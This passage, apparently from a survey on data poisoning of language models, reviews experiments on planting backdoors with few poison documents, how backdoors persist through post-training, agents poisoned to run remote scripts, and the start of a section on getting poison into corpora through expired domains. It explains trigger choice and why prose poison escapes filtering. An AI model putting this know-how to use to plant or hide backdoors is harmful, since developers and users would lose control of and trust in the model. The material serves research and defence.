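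Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the corpus. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

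Each poison document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Someone could use such a backdoor to make a model useless for reading a particular web page. The researchers chose this behaviour largely because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

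To measure it, they had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the model gives the m tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, the perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(−1/m)

Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which they found the text noticeably degraded. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50.

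### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

Models of all four sizes learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. Anthropic's charts show that by the end of training with 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by between 400 and 520 in the others. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

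The poison documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. This is more than expected from the recipe, probably because the models' own tokenizer split the random text into smaller pieces. The table compares this total with the standard corpus for each model and gives the number of documents needed to make up 0.1% of that corpus.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
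|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The smallest corpus in the study had 6 billion tokens, half as many as the one in the first row. In that corpus, 250 documents made up 0.007% of the tokens, about 43 times their share of the largest corpus.

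Anthropic's charts also show that in the two largest models, perplexity after the trigger began to rise, a sign of the backdoor forming, after training on 100 to 125 poisoned documents. This happened whether the corpus contained 250 or 500 of them. The runs with 100 therefore ended at about the point where the rise would have started. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so the true minimum may be lower than 250, the smallest number that worked.

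In the main comparison, model size and corpus size grew together. A larger corpus might weaken the attack by diluting the poison, while a larger model might strengthen it by learning faster, and the two effects could cancel out. The smallest model did respond later and more weakly to 250 poison documents than the others. But the extra runs suggest that dilution had little effect. For the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity climbed after roughly 150 to 250 poison documents, whether the corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

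### Density and order

To test other ways of mixing the data, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies throughout pretraining. This time, the target behaviour was for the model to switch from English to German. Each poison sample was an ordinary text with the trigger inserted at a random point and the next 300 tokens translated into German.

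In one experiment, each run started from a copy of the model saved halfway through pretraining and trained for 300 steps, with poisoning rates ranging from 0.1% to 5% across runs. The attack had similar success rates in runs that had received the same number of poison samples, although the runs with lower poisoning rates had trained on far more clean text by then.

The attack needed more poison samples in total when they made up a larger share of each poisoned training step. The shares tested were a tenth, a quarter and half of the 1,024 samples in a step, and the model's weights were adjusted once per step. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Few real attackers could concentrate their documents in the same steps, and 250 documents scattered through a large corpus would rarely fall in the same one.

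The timing of the poison in pretraining made little difference. The researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on poison alone for up to ten steps. All three switched languages reliably after four steps, which contained 4,096 poison samples. This shows that concentrating the poison is inefficient, although switching languages is also a different behaviour from producing gibberish. The researchers kept the size of the training adjustments the same for all three copies. The results were noisier with the larger adjustments originally used early in pretraining.

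### Clean training after the poison

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training several poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 steps without poison, and the backdoor's success rate fell from close to 100% in all of them. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers did not try to explain the pattern.

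Training on clean data can also help an attacker. After concentrated poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched languages in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger, which might have exposed the attack. Further training on clean text soon removed this behavior but left most of the backdoor in place. A backdoor planted early in training might therefore end up weaker but harder to find.

Training against the unwanted behaviour was much more effective. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on up to 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, about 100 of these examples reduced the rate to below 30%. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a developer could use this defence without knowing the trigger, but would have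 to know which behaviour to train against.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant made by Meta, to answer harmful requests when the trigger followed them and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poison samples the attack needed. They summarised the results for poison count β and dataset size n with a fitted formula:

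success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poison samples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The count is nearly constant because it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same range about as well, so extending this one to much larger datasets would be risky.

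The Llama experiment is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range suggests. For every poison sample, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They enlarged the set only with harmless instructions, so poison always made up half of the examples with harmful requests. Similarly, 57 photographs made up a large share of one person's folder in a face collection, though only a tiny share of the whole collection.

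An experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo avoided this problem. The target behaviour was again answering in German, and every clean example showed the opposite, an English question answered in English. The success rate still passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poison samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

The size of the training steps had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples, the researchers needed 20 poison samples to pass 80% at the largest step size and 90 samples at one sixteenth of that size.

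Order mattered more in fine-tuning than it had in pretraining. The attack on Llama worked best when the researchers shuffled the poisoned samples into the other data. When all the poisoned samples came first, later clean examples gradually erased the backdoor, and almost none of it remained after 100,000 of them. When the poisoned samples came last, 100 were enough to create a backdoor, but 20 had no effect. Yet 20 at the beginning left a backdoor that some later clean training did not fully remove. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this difference, but they suspect that fine-tuning on clean data first somehow made the harmful behaviour harder to learn.

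### Why corpus size might drop out

The logistic classifier from the first section suggests a possible reason for the near-constant count. An input with the trigger has the score s = −4 + w, and only poison samples change the trigger's weight w. Suppose that the developer goes through the data once and that each poison sample raises w in proportion to the remaining error:

Δw = c(1 − p), where 1 − p = 1 / (1 + e^(w − 4))

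The constant c combines the size of the training step with everything else that affects how strongly one sample counts. If the steps are small, w grows almost smoothly with the number n of poison samples, so

dw/dn = c / (1 + e^(w − 4))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^(w − 4) and integrating from w = 0 gives

w + e^(w − 4) − e^(−4) = cn

The number of clean samples does not appear in this equation. A clean sample leaves w where it was, so it makes no difference whether a thousand or a billion of them come between two poison samples. With c = 0.05, the equation gives these values:

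| Poison samples | Weight w | Probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 | 16% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 250 | 5.9 | 87% |
| 541 | 7.0 | 95% |

The probability equals the attack success rate if the model samples its output from its own probabilities, as the language models did in the gibberish test. The value of c is illustrative, chosen to put the numbers in the range of the experiment. With c = 0.1, half as many samples would be enough. The equation therefore suggests why the corpus size might not matter, but it cannot explain why 250 documents were enough. The real models also changed more abruptly than the equation predicts, with almost no effect at 100 documents and a steep rise soon after, perhaps because they first had to learn a feature for the trigger.

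The derivation assumes, among other things, that the developer makes one pass through the data with a fixed step size. If the developer makes several passes, each poison sample counts several times. Developers also usually reduce the step size during training, so poison samples seen late in training count for less. When Souly and colleagues reduced the step size while training Llama, poison at the end of the data became much less effective. The toy model also exaggerates the effect of step size. It predicts that steps one sixteenth as large would require 16 times as many samples, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed 4.5 times as many.

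The toy model's most important assumption for dilution is that the other weights stay fixed and clean samples don't affect w. Ordinary inputs therefore keep a score of −4. In a language model, the trigger shares most of its weights with other text, so clean samples can partly overwrite what the model learned from the poison. Many developers also apply a penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, including steps without poison. Because of both effects, a larger corpus would weaken the backdoor a little, as further clean training did in the experiments.

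### When one sample is enough

In the toy model, a single poison sample can have the same effect as many if its trigger is strong enough. If the trigger feature equals 10 instead of 1, both in the poison and in later inputs, and c = 0.05, the first poison sample raises w by 0.05 · 10 · 0.982 ≈ 0.49. A triggered input then scores −4 + 10 · 0.49 = 0.9, a probability of 71%.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* that one poison sample can be enough to backdoor certain models. Earlier proofs had assumed an omniscient attacker, who knows every training example. The attacker in the 2025 proofs doesn't need to see any of them, but still needs to know much more than Chen and colleagues' attacker did, including the model's design, the training method and its settings, the number of training examples n, and limits on the size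 of the inputs and the model's outputs.

For a linear classifier, the developer chooses a list of weights f that minimises

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f·xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), and C determines how heavily errors count compared with large weights. The proof is easiest to follow if the clean data leave some direction unused, for example a pixel that is black in every image. The attacker adds one sample of length r in that direction with the label 1. The weight w for this direction then affects only two terms:

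½w² + C · max(0, 1 − rw)

If r is greater than 1/√C, the sum is smallest at w = 1/r, where the poison sample scores 1. If ordinary scores never fall below −B, the attacker can add B times the poison sample to any input, which raises its score to at least 0, and the classifier gives the attacker's label. The model's answers to clean inputs don't change, because those inputs have no component in the direction the attacker used.

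Most attackers won't know of an unused direction, so Peinemann and colleagues let them choose one at random. When inputs consist of thousands of numbers, a random direction is very likely to be almost at right angles to every training example. Let R be the greatest length of a clean example and τ a limit on the size of the cosine of the angle between the poison sample and any clean one. The proof then requires

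r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

If τ is 0, this reduces to the earlier condition, r > 1/√C. Otherwise, one sample is still enough, but its required length grows roughly in proportion to the dataset size, n. With 50,000 training images and τ = 0.1, the proof requires a poison sample about 5,000 times as long as the longest clean image, which no image file could hold.

In practice, much shorter samples worked. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets, including spam, phishing sites and photographs of vehicles and animals. In all the classification tasks, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every test input with the trigger. Their accuracy on clean inputs sometimes fell modestly. For three of the datasets, the poison sample was no longer than the longest clean example. The trigger for the photographs, however, was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so an ordinary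 picture probably could not contain it. The researchers left open whether a detector would find the poison sample, though an extremely long one should be easy to spot.

A 2026 revision extended the proof to neural networks of any depth made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The proof requires very wide layers, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and no bias terms, which are constants usually added to each unit's input. Without bias terms, doubling an input doubles the network's output. The attacker can then add such a large copy of the poison sample to an input that the original input hardly affects the answer.

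Peinemann and colleagues hypothesized that one poison sample can backdoor any machine-learning model, but they proved it only for certain types, which don't include transformers. Their attack also scales up the numbers in the poison sample, which can't be done with a document, although Anthropic points out that an attacker sure of getting one web page into a corpus could make the page longer.

### Why 250 is not a universal number

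People often shorten the result of Souly and colleagues to the claim that 250 documents can corrupt any model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, gives the tested range of model sizes, but it states as a general rule that the count matters and does not mention that the attack only taught the models to write gibberish. Anthropic's summary more carefully describes "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

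Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant because almost any random token will do after the trigger, and each poison document contained hundreds of them to learn from. To run a particular harmful command, however, a model must write exact text in a suitable situation. Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass a model's safety guardrails. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, combines results on many kinds of attack on AI agents but does not assume that a success rate measured in one experiment applies to another.

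The study's largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is also much smaller than the largest current models. The study used from half to double the standard amount of training data, or 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, while many developers now train on far more. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents. This follows if the number needed stays nearly constant beyond the sizes they tested, which nobody has shown.

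The 72 models were also plain text predictors that had not been trained to act as assistants. The experiments with German answers suggest that later training could remove at least some backdoors, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic post-training.

The 250 documents are those in the finished training set, and an attacker might have to publish many more web pages for that many to get through collection and filtering. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training set, rather than the exact number needed, the main obstacle for attackers.

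## Backdoors in pretraining text that survive later training

Turning one of Souly and colleagues' text predictors into a chatbot or an agent would require further training on selected examples, which might remove the backdoor without the developer noticing. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first test of this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models on a poisoned corpus, trained them into chatbots on clean data, and measured how much of the poisoning's effect remained.

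### Four behaviours after chatbot training

The researchers trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The poison was fabricated chats between a user and an assistant, placed at random positions in the corpus. It made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. An outsider would not know how the developer's chatbot marks the beginning of each speaker's turn, so the researchers used the chat formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format of their own chatbots. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and harmless answers, followed by preference training with data from the same collections.

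Zhang and colleagues tried four target behaviours, each in separate models. Three were meant to follow a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which may contain confidential instructions) and complying with a harmful request. The fourth, which had no trigger and so was not a backdoor, was preferring one product to a rival or getting a comparison wrong, for example by claiming that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

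| Target behaviour | Measure | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% with the trigger, no different from a clean model without it |
| Repeating the prompt | Share of the prompt repeated, taking the best of several answers | More than a handwritten request extracted from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Share of answers that a safety classifier flagged | No consistent difference from a clean model |
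| False or slanted comparisons | Which of two prepared answers the model finds more probable | A consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

Three of the four behaviours therefore survived, by a modest standard. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. The comparison test measures which of two prepared sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and the model doesn't have to write either one. Planted preferences can also fade after fine-tuning, as they did in an experiment described in the next section.

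The models trained to comply with harmful requests reacted to the trigger mostly by becoming incoherent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They also suggested that the models may have been too weak to answer such requests coherently, since they had been trained on only about 5% of the data in the full training recipe. A more capable model might have learned the behaviour better.

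Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates to find the lowest that worked. At 0.01% it was about as effective as at 0.1%, and at 0.001% it still clearly survived post-training in models of every size. It did not clearly survive at 0.0001%. A rate of 0.001% is one million tokens, not far from the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues. Both figures are for gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the other three behaviours below 0.1%.

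### When clean training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can outlast safety training. The researchers trained backdoors into their own models, then gave the models clean safety training, which failed to remove them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, planting the backdoors required a whole fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. The experiment therefore does not show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor by adding documents to a corpus.

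By contrast, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that later training on clean data almost eliminated a backdoor's effect. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. When they poisoned 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, the models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. That rate fell to almost zero after reinforcement learning with a reward model on clean human preferences. It was also almost zero after direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, although in that test they had poisoned only 0.5% of the refusals.

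However, some trace of the backdoor remained. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned 5% of the preference data for the reward model, the trigger worked again after reinforcement learning. Poisoning the same share of preference data had no meaningful effect on models that had not been poisoned earlier. A developer who measured the success rate after clean preference training would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, although the training had only made it inactive.

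These results may differ from those of *Sleeper Agents* because the clean data trained directly against the behaviour that the trigger was meant to produce. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data dealt with harmful requests, as did the safety training in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the harmful-request backdoor also disappeared. Souly and colleagues likewise removed their language-switching backdoor with examples of German questions answered in English. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the gibberish backdoor survived thousands of coherent answers, each of which is an example of not writing gibberish. That backdoor's target behaviour was much simpler, and with 100 million tokens of poison it may have been much stronger to begin with.

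### Pretraining a command-line agent on poisoned text

All these backdoors changed only what a model wrote. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent take a harmful action, in this case running a remote script. Their agents worked at a command line. A user asked for something in ordinary language, the model wrote a command, and the computer ran it.

The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Each model trained once on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison in the main experiments. Post-training had three stages, all with clean data:

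- Supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half about using a command line and half about general tasks, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers.
- Preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
- Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

The attacker in this experiment could only add text to the pretraining corpus. They did not know the model's design, its other training data or the chat format of the finished agent.

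Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison, which they call demonstrations and declarations. The demonstrations were fabricated conversations, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. The user's turn contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The conversations used 32 public chat formats, but not the one the agent would later use. The declarations were ordinary technical prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Both kinds covered many technical topics so that a model would learn the link rather than a particular passage.

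They also compared two triggers. One was a string of characters that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path that contained a certain company's name. The researchers, who work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, used "anthropic" in invented paths. Such paths would occur naturally on a computer at the targeted company, so the attacker would not have to do anything after publishing the poisoned text. Wallace and colleagues' attack on a review classifier also used a film title as its trigger, which ordinary reviewers supplied.

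### Thirty-two attempts at each task

The main results use Pass@32, which counts the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues tested each agent on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. They chose Pass@32 because an agent in use will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

This measure can make a weak backdoor look strong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success is

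1 − (1 − p)^32

For p = 2%, this is 1 − 0.98^32, or about 48%. Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, is a better guide to the risk in any one request. The table gives both measures after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs, with Pass@1 in brackets.

| Poison and trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, company path | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
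| Prose, rare string | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Conversations, company path | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Conversations, rare string | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

In the largest model, the company path made the agent write the command in about half of all single attempts, while the rare string did so in fewer than one in fifty.

The 4-billion-parameter model's chance of writing the command must have varied widely from one prompt to another. If it had been 1.8% on every prompt with the rare string, Pass@32 would have been about 44%, but the measured figure was only 10.5%. The agent wrote the command about 17% of the time (1.8 divided by 10.5) on roughly one prompt in ten, and never in 32 attempts on the rest. An attacker who could find out which kinds of task the agent is vulnerable on would succeed much more often than the 1.8% average.

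Hu and colleagues counted a command whenever it appeared in an answer. They used another language model to check whether the commands in a sample of answers from models trained on prose would work. It classified 98.5% of the commands written after a company path, and 93.7% of those written after the rare string, as able to download and run the script if entered as written.

### What each training stage did

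In the 4-billion-parameter models with prose poison and the company path, Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A freshly pretrained model has not learned the chat format of the test prompts and often fails to respond to them as an assistant would, so the rise during fine-tuning does not mean that the clean examples taught the backdoor. The figure after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs.

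This makes it hard to measure how much fine-tuning weakened the backdoor. A comparison would need a success rate from before fine-tuning, but the pretrained models could not yet do the test properly. The backdoor may have weakened considerably during fine-tuning and still worked on most prompts.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, could make that comparison because they planted a backdoor in finished models that already followed instructions. Their scenario was a dishonest model supplier, so their results, like those of *Sleeper Agents*, are evidence about persistence, not injection. They then trained the models as software-engineering agents on clean data, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives the single-attempt success rate on 100 prompts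 containing the trigger.

| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly affected the rest. In another test, where the trigger came as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 prompts, so the difference is six answers, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know what caused it.

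The backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent also survived reinforcement learning, probably because, again, the agent never loses reward for obeying a trigger that doesn't appear in its training tasks.

The later stages in Hu and colleagues' experiment were also short. Preference training made three passes over 9,369 pairs, 128 at a time, so it adjusted the model only about 220 times, and its peak step size was one fortieth of that in fine-tuning. The pairs were about safe conversation, not commands. The success rate stayed at around 92%, but this is weak evidence about what longer preference training on more relevant data would do. Reinforcement learning used 200 tasks that each needed a single reply, far less training than a company would use for a commercial agent.

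### Why prose worked better than conversations

In the 4-billion-parameter model, with the company path as the trigger, prose reached 92.7% and conversations reached 3.2%. Hu and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because the conversations were much more like the situation in which the agent would later act.

They hypothesize that the two kinds of poison teach the model different things. Poisoned conversations teach it to respond to certain messages in a certain way. Clean fine-tuning may overwrite this habit because it includes many conversations in which the assistant responds differently. Poisoned prose instead teaches the model a false fact, that a certain path calls for a certain command. Fine-tuning shows the model how to use a command line, but no clean example contradicts the false fact. The finished agent then applies it when choosing a command for such a path.

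This requires a model to act on a fact that it has only read, in a situation unlike the documents that stated it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models can do this. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 fabricated documents about a false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One of the 24 facts they tried was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F, instead of 350 °F. The models mostly used the false version in tasks that involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven. They also kept to most of the false facts when another model argued against those facts for four turns, or when the researchers told them in a prompt that their training had included something false.

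Training on many different types of document carried the false fact over to new tasks better than training on rewordings of a single description. Plausibility also mattered. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A statement about files at one company contradicts nothing that a model has learned, so it probably has the same effect as a plausible fact.

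Slocum and colleagues used fabricated documents for half of their training data, 500 times the share in Hu and colleagues' corpus, and did not train the models on clean data afterwards. Their results make the hypothesis plausible but do not test whether facts survive later training better than habits do.

Hu and colleagues' own comparison does not settle the question either. Models trained on conversations hardly ever wrote the command at any stage, including immediately after pretraining. They may have learned the behaviour and lost it during fine-tuning, as the hypothesis assumes, or they may have learned it only for the 32 chat formats in the poison and never applied it to the new format. Testing the pretrained models in the original formats would help distinguish these explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pretrained models reproduced some of the planted behaviours almost perfectly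 in the formats of the poison, and those behaviours did carry over to a new format.

The poisoned prose also came in more styles than the poisoned conversations (50 versus 20), which might account for part of the gap, given what Slocum and colleagues found about variety. A fairer test would give both kinds of poison the same variety and the same number of mentions of the command.

Whatever the cause, the result means that poisoned text is harder to filter out of training data. A developer could catch fabricated conversations by removing web pages that look like chat transcripts. Poisoned technical prose has no such recognisable structure, so a developer would have to know the trigger or the command to find it.

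### Rare strings and everyday paths

With prose poison, the company path was far more effective than the rare string (92.7% against 10.5%). Part of this difference probably arose because the researchers tested the two triggers on different tasks.

To test the rare string, the researchers attached a short extract that contained it, such as a chat message or part of a log file, to an unrelated task like listing recently changed files. They left out tasks that involved downloading or installing something, since such tasks might have prompted the command by themselves. To succeed, the backdoor had to make the agent drop what the user had asked for. To test the company path, they included it in requests to set up a system. Downloading and running a setup script is an ordinary way to do this, so the backdoor only had to determine which script the agent chose.

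The position of the rare string made little difference. When the researchers inserted it at a random point in the task, without the extract, Pass@32 was 12.5%. They did not test the rare string in setup requests or the company path in unrelated tasks, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap is due to the trigger.

A trigger that occurs in setup requests at the targeted company is useful to an attacker because running a script in response to those requests is normal behavior for the model and looks normal to a person watching. The models also learned the general pattern, not just a list of paths. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models responded to 92.0% of prompts containing new paths and 92.2% of prompts containing paths from the poisoned data.

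As one control, the researchers trained a model of each size on unpoisoned text and gave it all the prompts with triggers. None of these models wrote the attacker's command, so the prompts alone did not cause it. As a second control, they gave the poisoned models prompts without a trigger. On 300 ordinary command-line tasks, the fully trained agents never wrote the command. On the tasks from the rare-string test, with the string removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts.

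Hu and colleagues do not report results for setup requests in which the path contains another company's name or no company name, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depended on the name. If the agents also ran the script for paths containing other companies' names, the attack would affect more people but be easier to discover.

Tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. At 4 billion parameters, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests after pretraining, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After reinforcement learning, the poisoned models trained on prose began their commands correctly in 67.2% of ordinary tasks and produced exactly the expected command in 11.5%. The clean model's rates were 64.6% and 11.9%.

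### Model size and the amount of poison

When the poison was prose, the attack's average success rose with model size for both triggers. Every model trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the rise was not due to larger models receiving more of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

The trend is less regular in individual runs. With the company path, Pass@32 ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle one (1.7 billion) and from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest, so the smallest model's best run beat the middle model's worst. With the rare string, the largest model's score ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Three runs at each of three sizes are enough to show a rise, but too few to predict how a model a hundred times larger would behave.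 In Zhang and colleagues' study, only the prompt-repeating attack became clearly more effective with model size.

The researchers then reduced the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model, using prose and the rare string. Pretraining is expensive, so each figure comes from one run.

| Poison documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
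| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 documents, 14 of 1,000 prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, and about one in 1,400 individual attempts succeeded. The same tasks never produced the command without the trigger, so the backdoor was real but weak. It worked slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance differences between runs.

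Other single runs show how large such differences can be. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poison documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with the rare string, while the larger model reached only 0.8% with the same number of documents in 100 billion tokens. The smaller model also did better than all three models of its size trained on ten times as many poison documents, the best of which reached 9.4%. These figures fit neither a steady rise with model size nor a constant number of documents. More runs would show whether the smaller corpus helped or the result was due to chance.

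The attack failed completely in all five runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes. That number had been enough to teach Souly and colleagues' models to write gibberish. But these documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. The agents also had to reproduce an exact command after three further stages of training. No run tested the company path, the stronger trigger, with 2,500 documents at 4 billion parameters. At 1.7 billion, 2,500 documents gave a Pass@32 of 0.2% after fine-tuning and 0.0% after reinforcement learning.

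### Larger models, mid-training and other behaviours

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in the largest commercial models, because they saw no sign that its rise with model size was levelling off. But commercial models also go through much longer post-training, and nobody has published a test of larger size and longer post-training together.

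Zhang and colleagues proposed that a developer add a harmless backdoor, at several known poisoning rates, to the corpus of a large model it was going to train anyway, and check after every stage whether the trigger still worked. This would replace guesses about scale with a measurement and add little to the cost of training, but only the companies that train such models could do it.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on a mixture with a larger share of high-quality data. Hu and colleagues did not include this stage in their experiments. Mid-training could weaken a backdoor, as further training on clean text did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. It could also strengthen one if some of the poisoned text passed for high-quality data and the developer repeated it. Well-written technical prose would be more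 likely to pass than gibberish.

The agents also learned one fixed command, which they could memorise word for word. Hu and colleagues do not show that an attacker could plant a behaviour that adapts to its context, such as adding a security flaw suited to whatever program a coding agent is working on. The agent would have to recognise a new situation and work out what to write, and developers might have no single string to search for. Slocum and colleagues' models did apply false facts flexibly in new tasks, but they learned them from far more text and had no clean training afterwards.

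None of this is evidence that any released model contains such a backdoor, and Matsuoka warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as if they were. Matsuoka also points out that the damage depends on the agent's permissions. An agent without network access cannot fetch a remote script, even if it has learned to try, and a developer can have a separate program check each command before the computer runs it.

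## How fabricated text reaches a training corpus

The pretraining experiments in the last two sections began with the poison already in the corpus. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that hundreds of papers had studied the effects of poison already in a dataset, and asked whether an attacker could get it there at all.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

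Many large image datasets are published as a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because distributing the pictures themselves would be expensive or would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who trains on such a dataset must download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the listed addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

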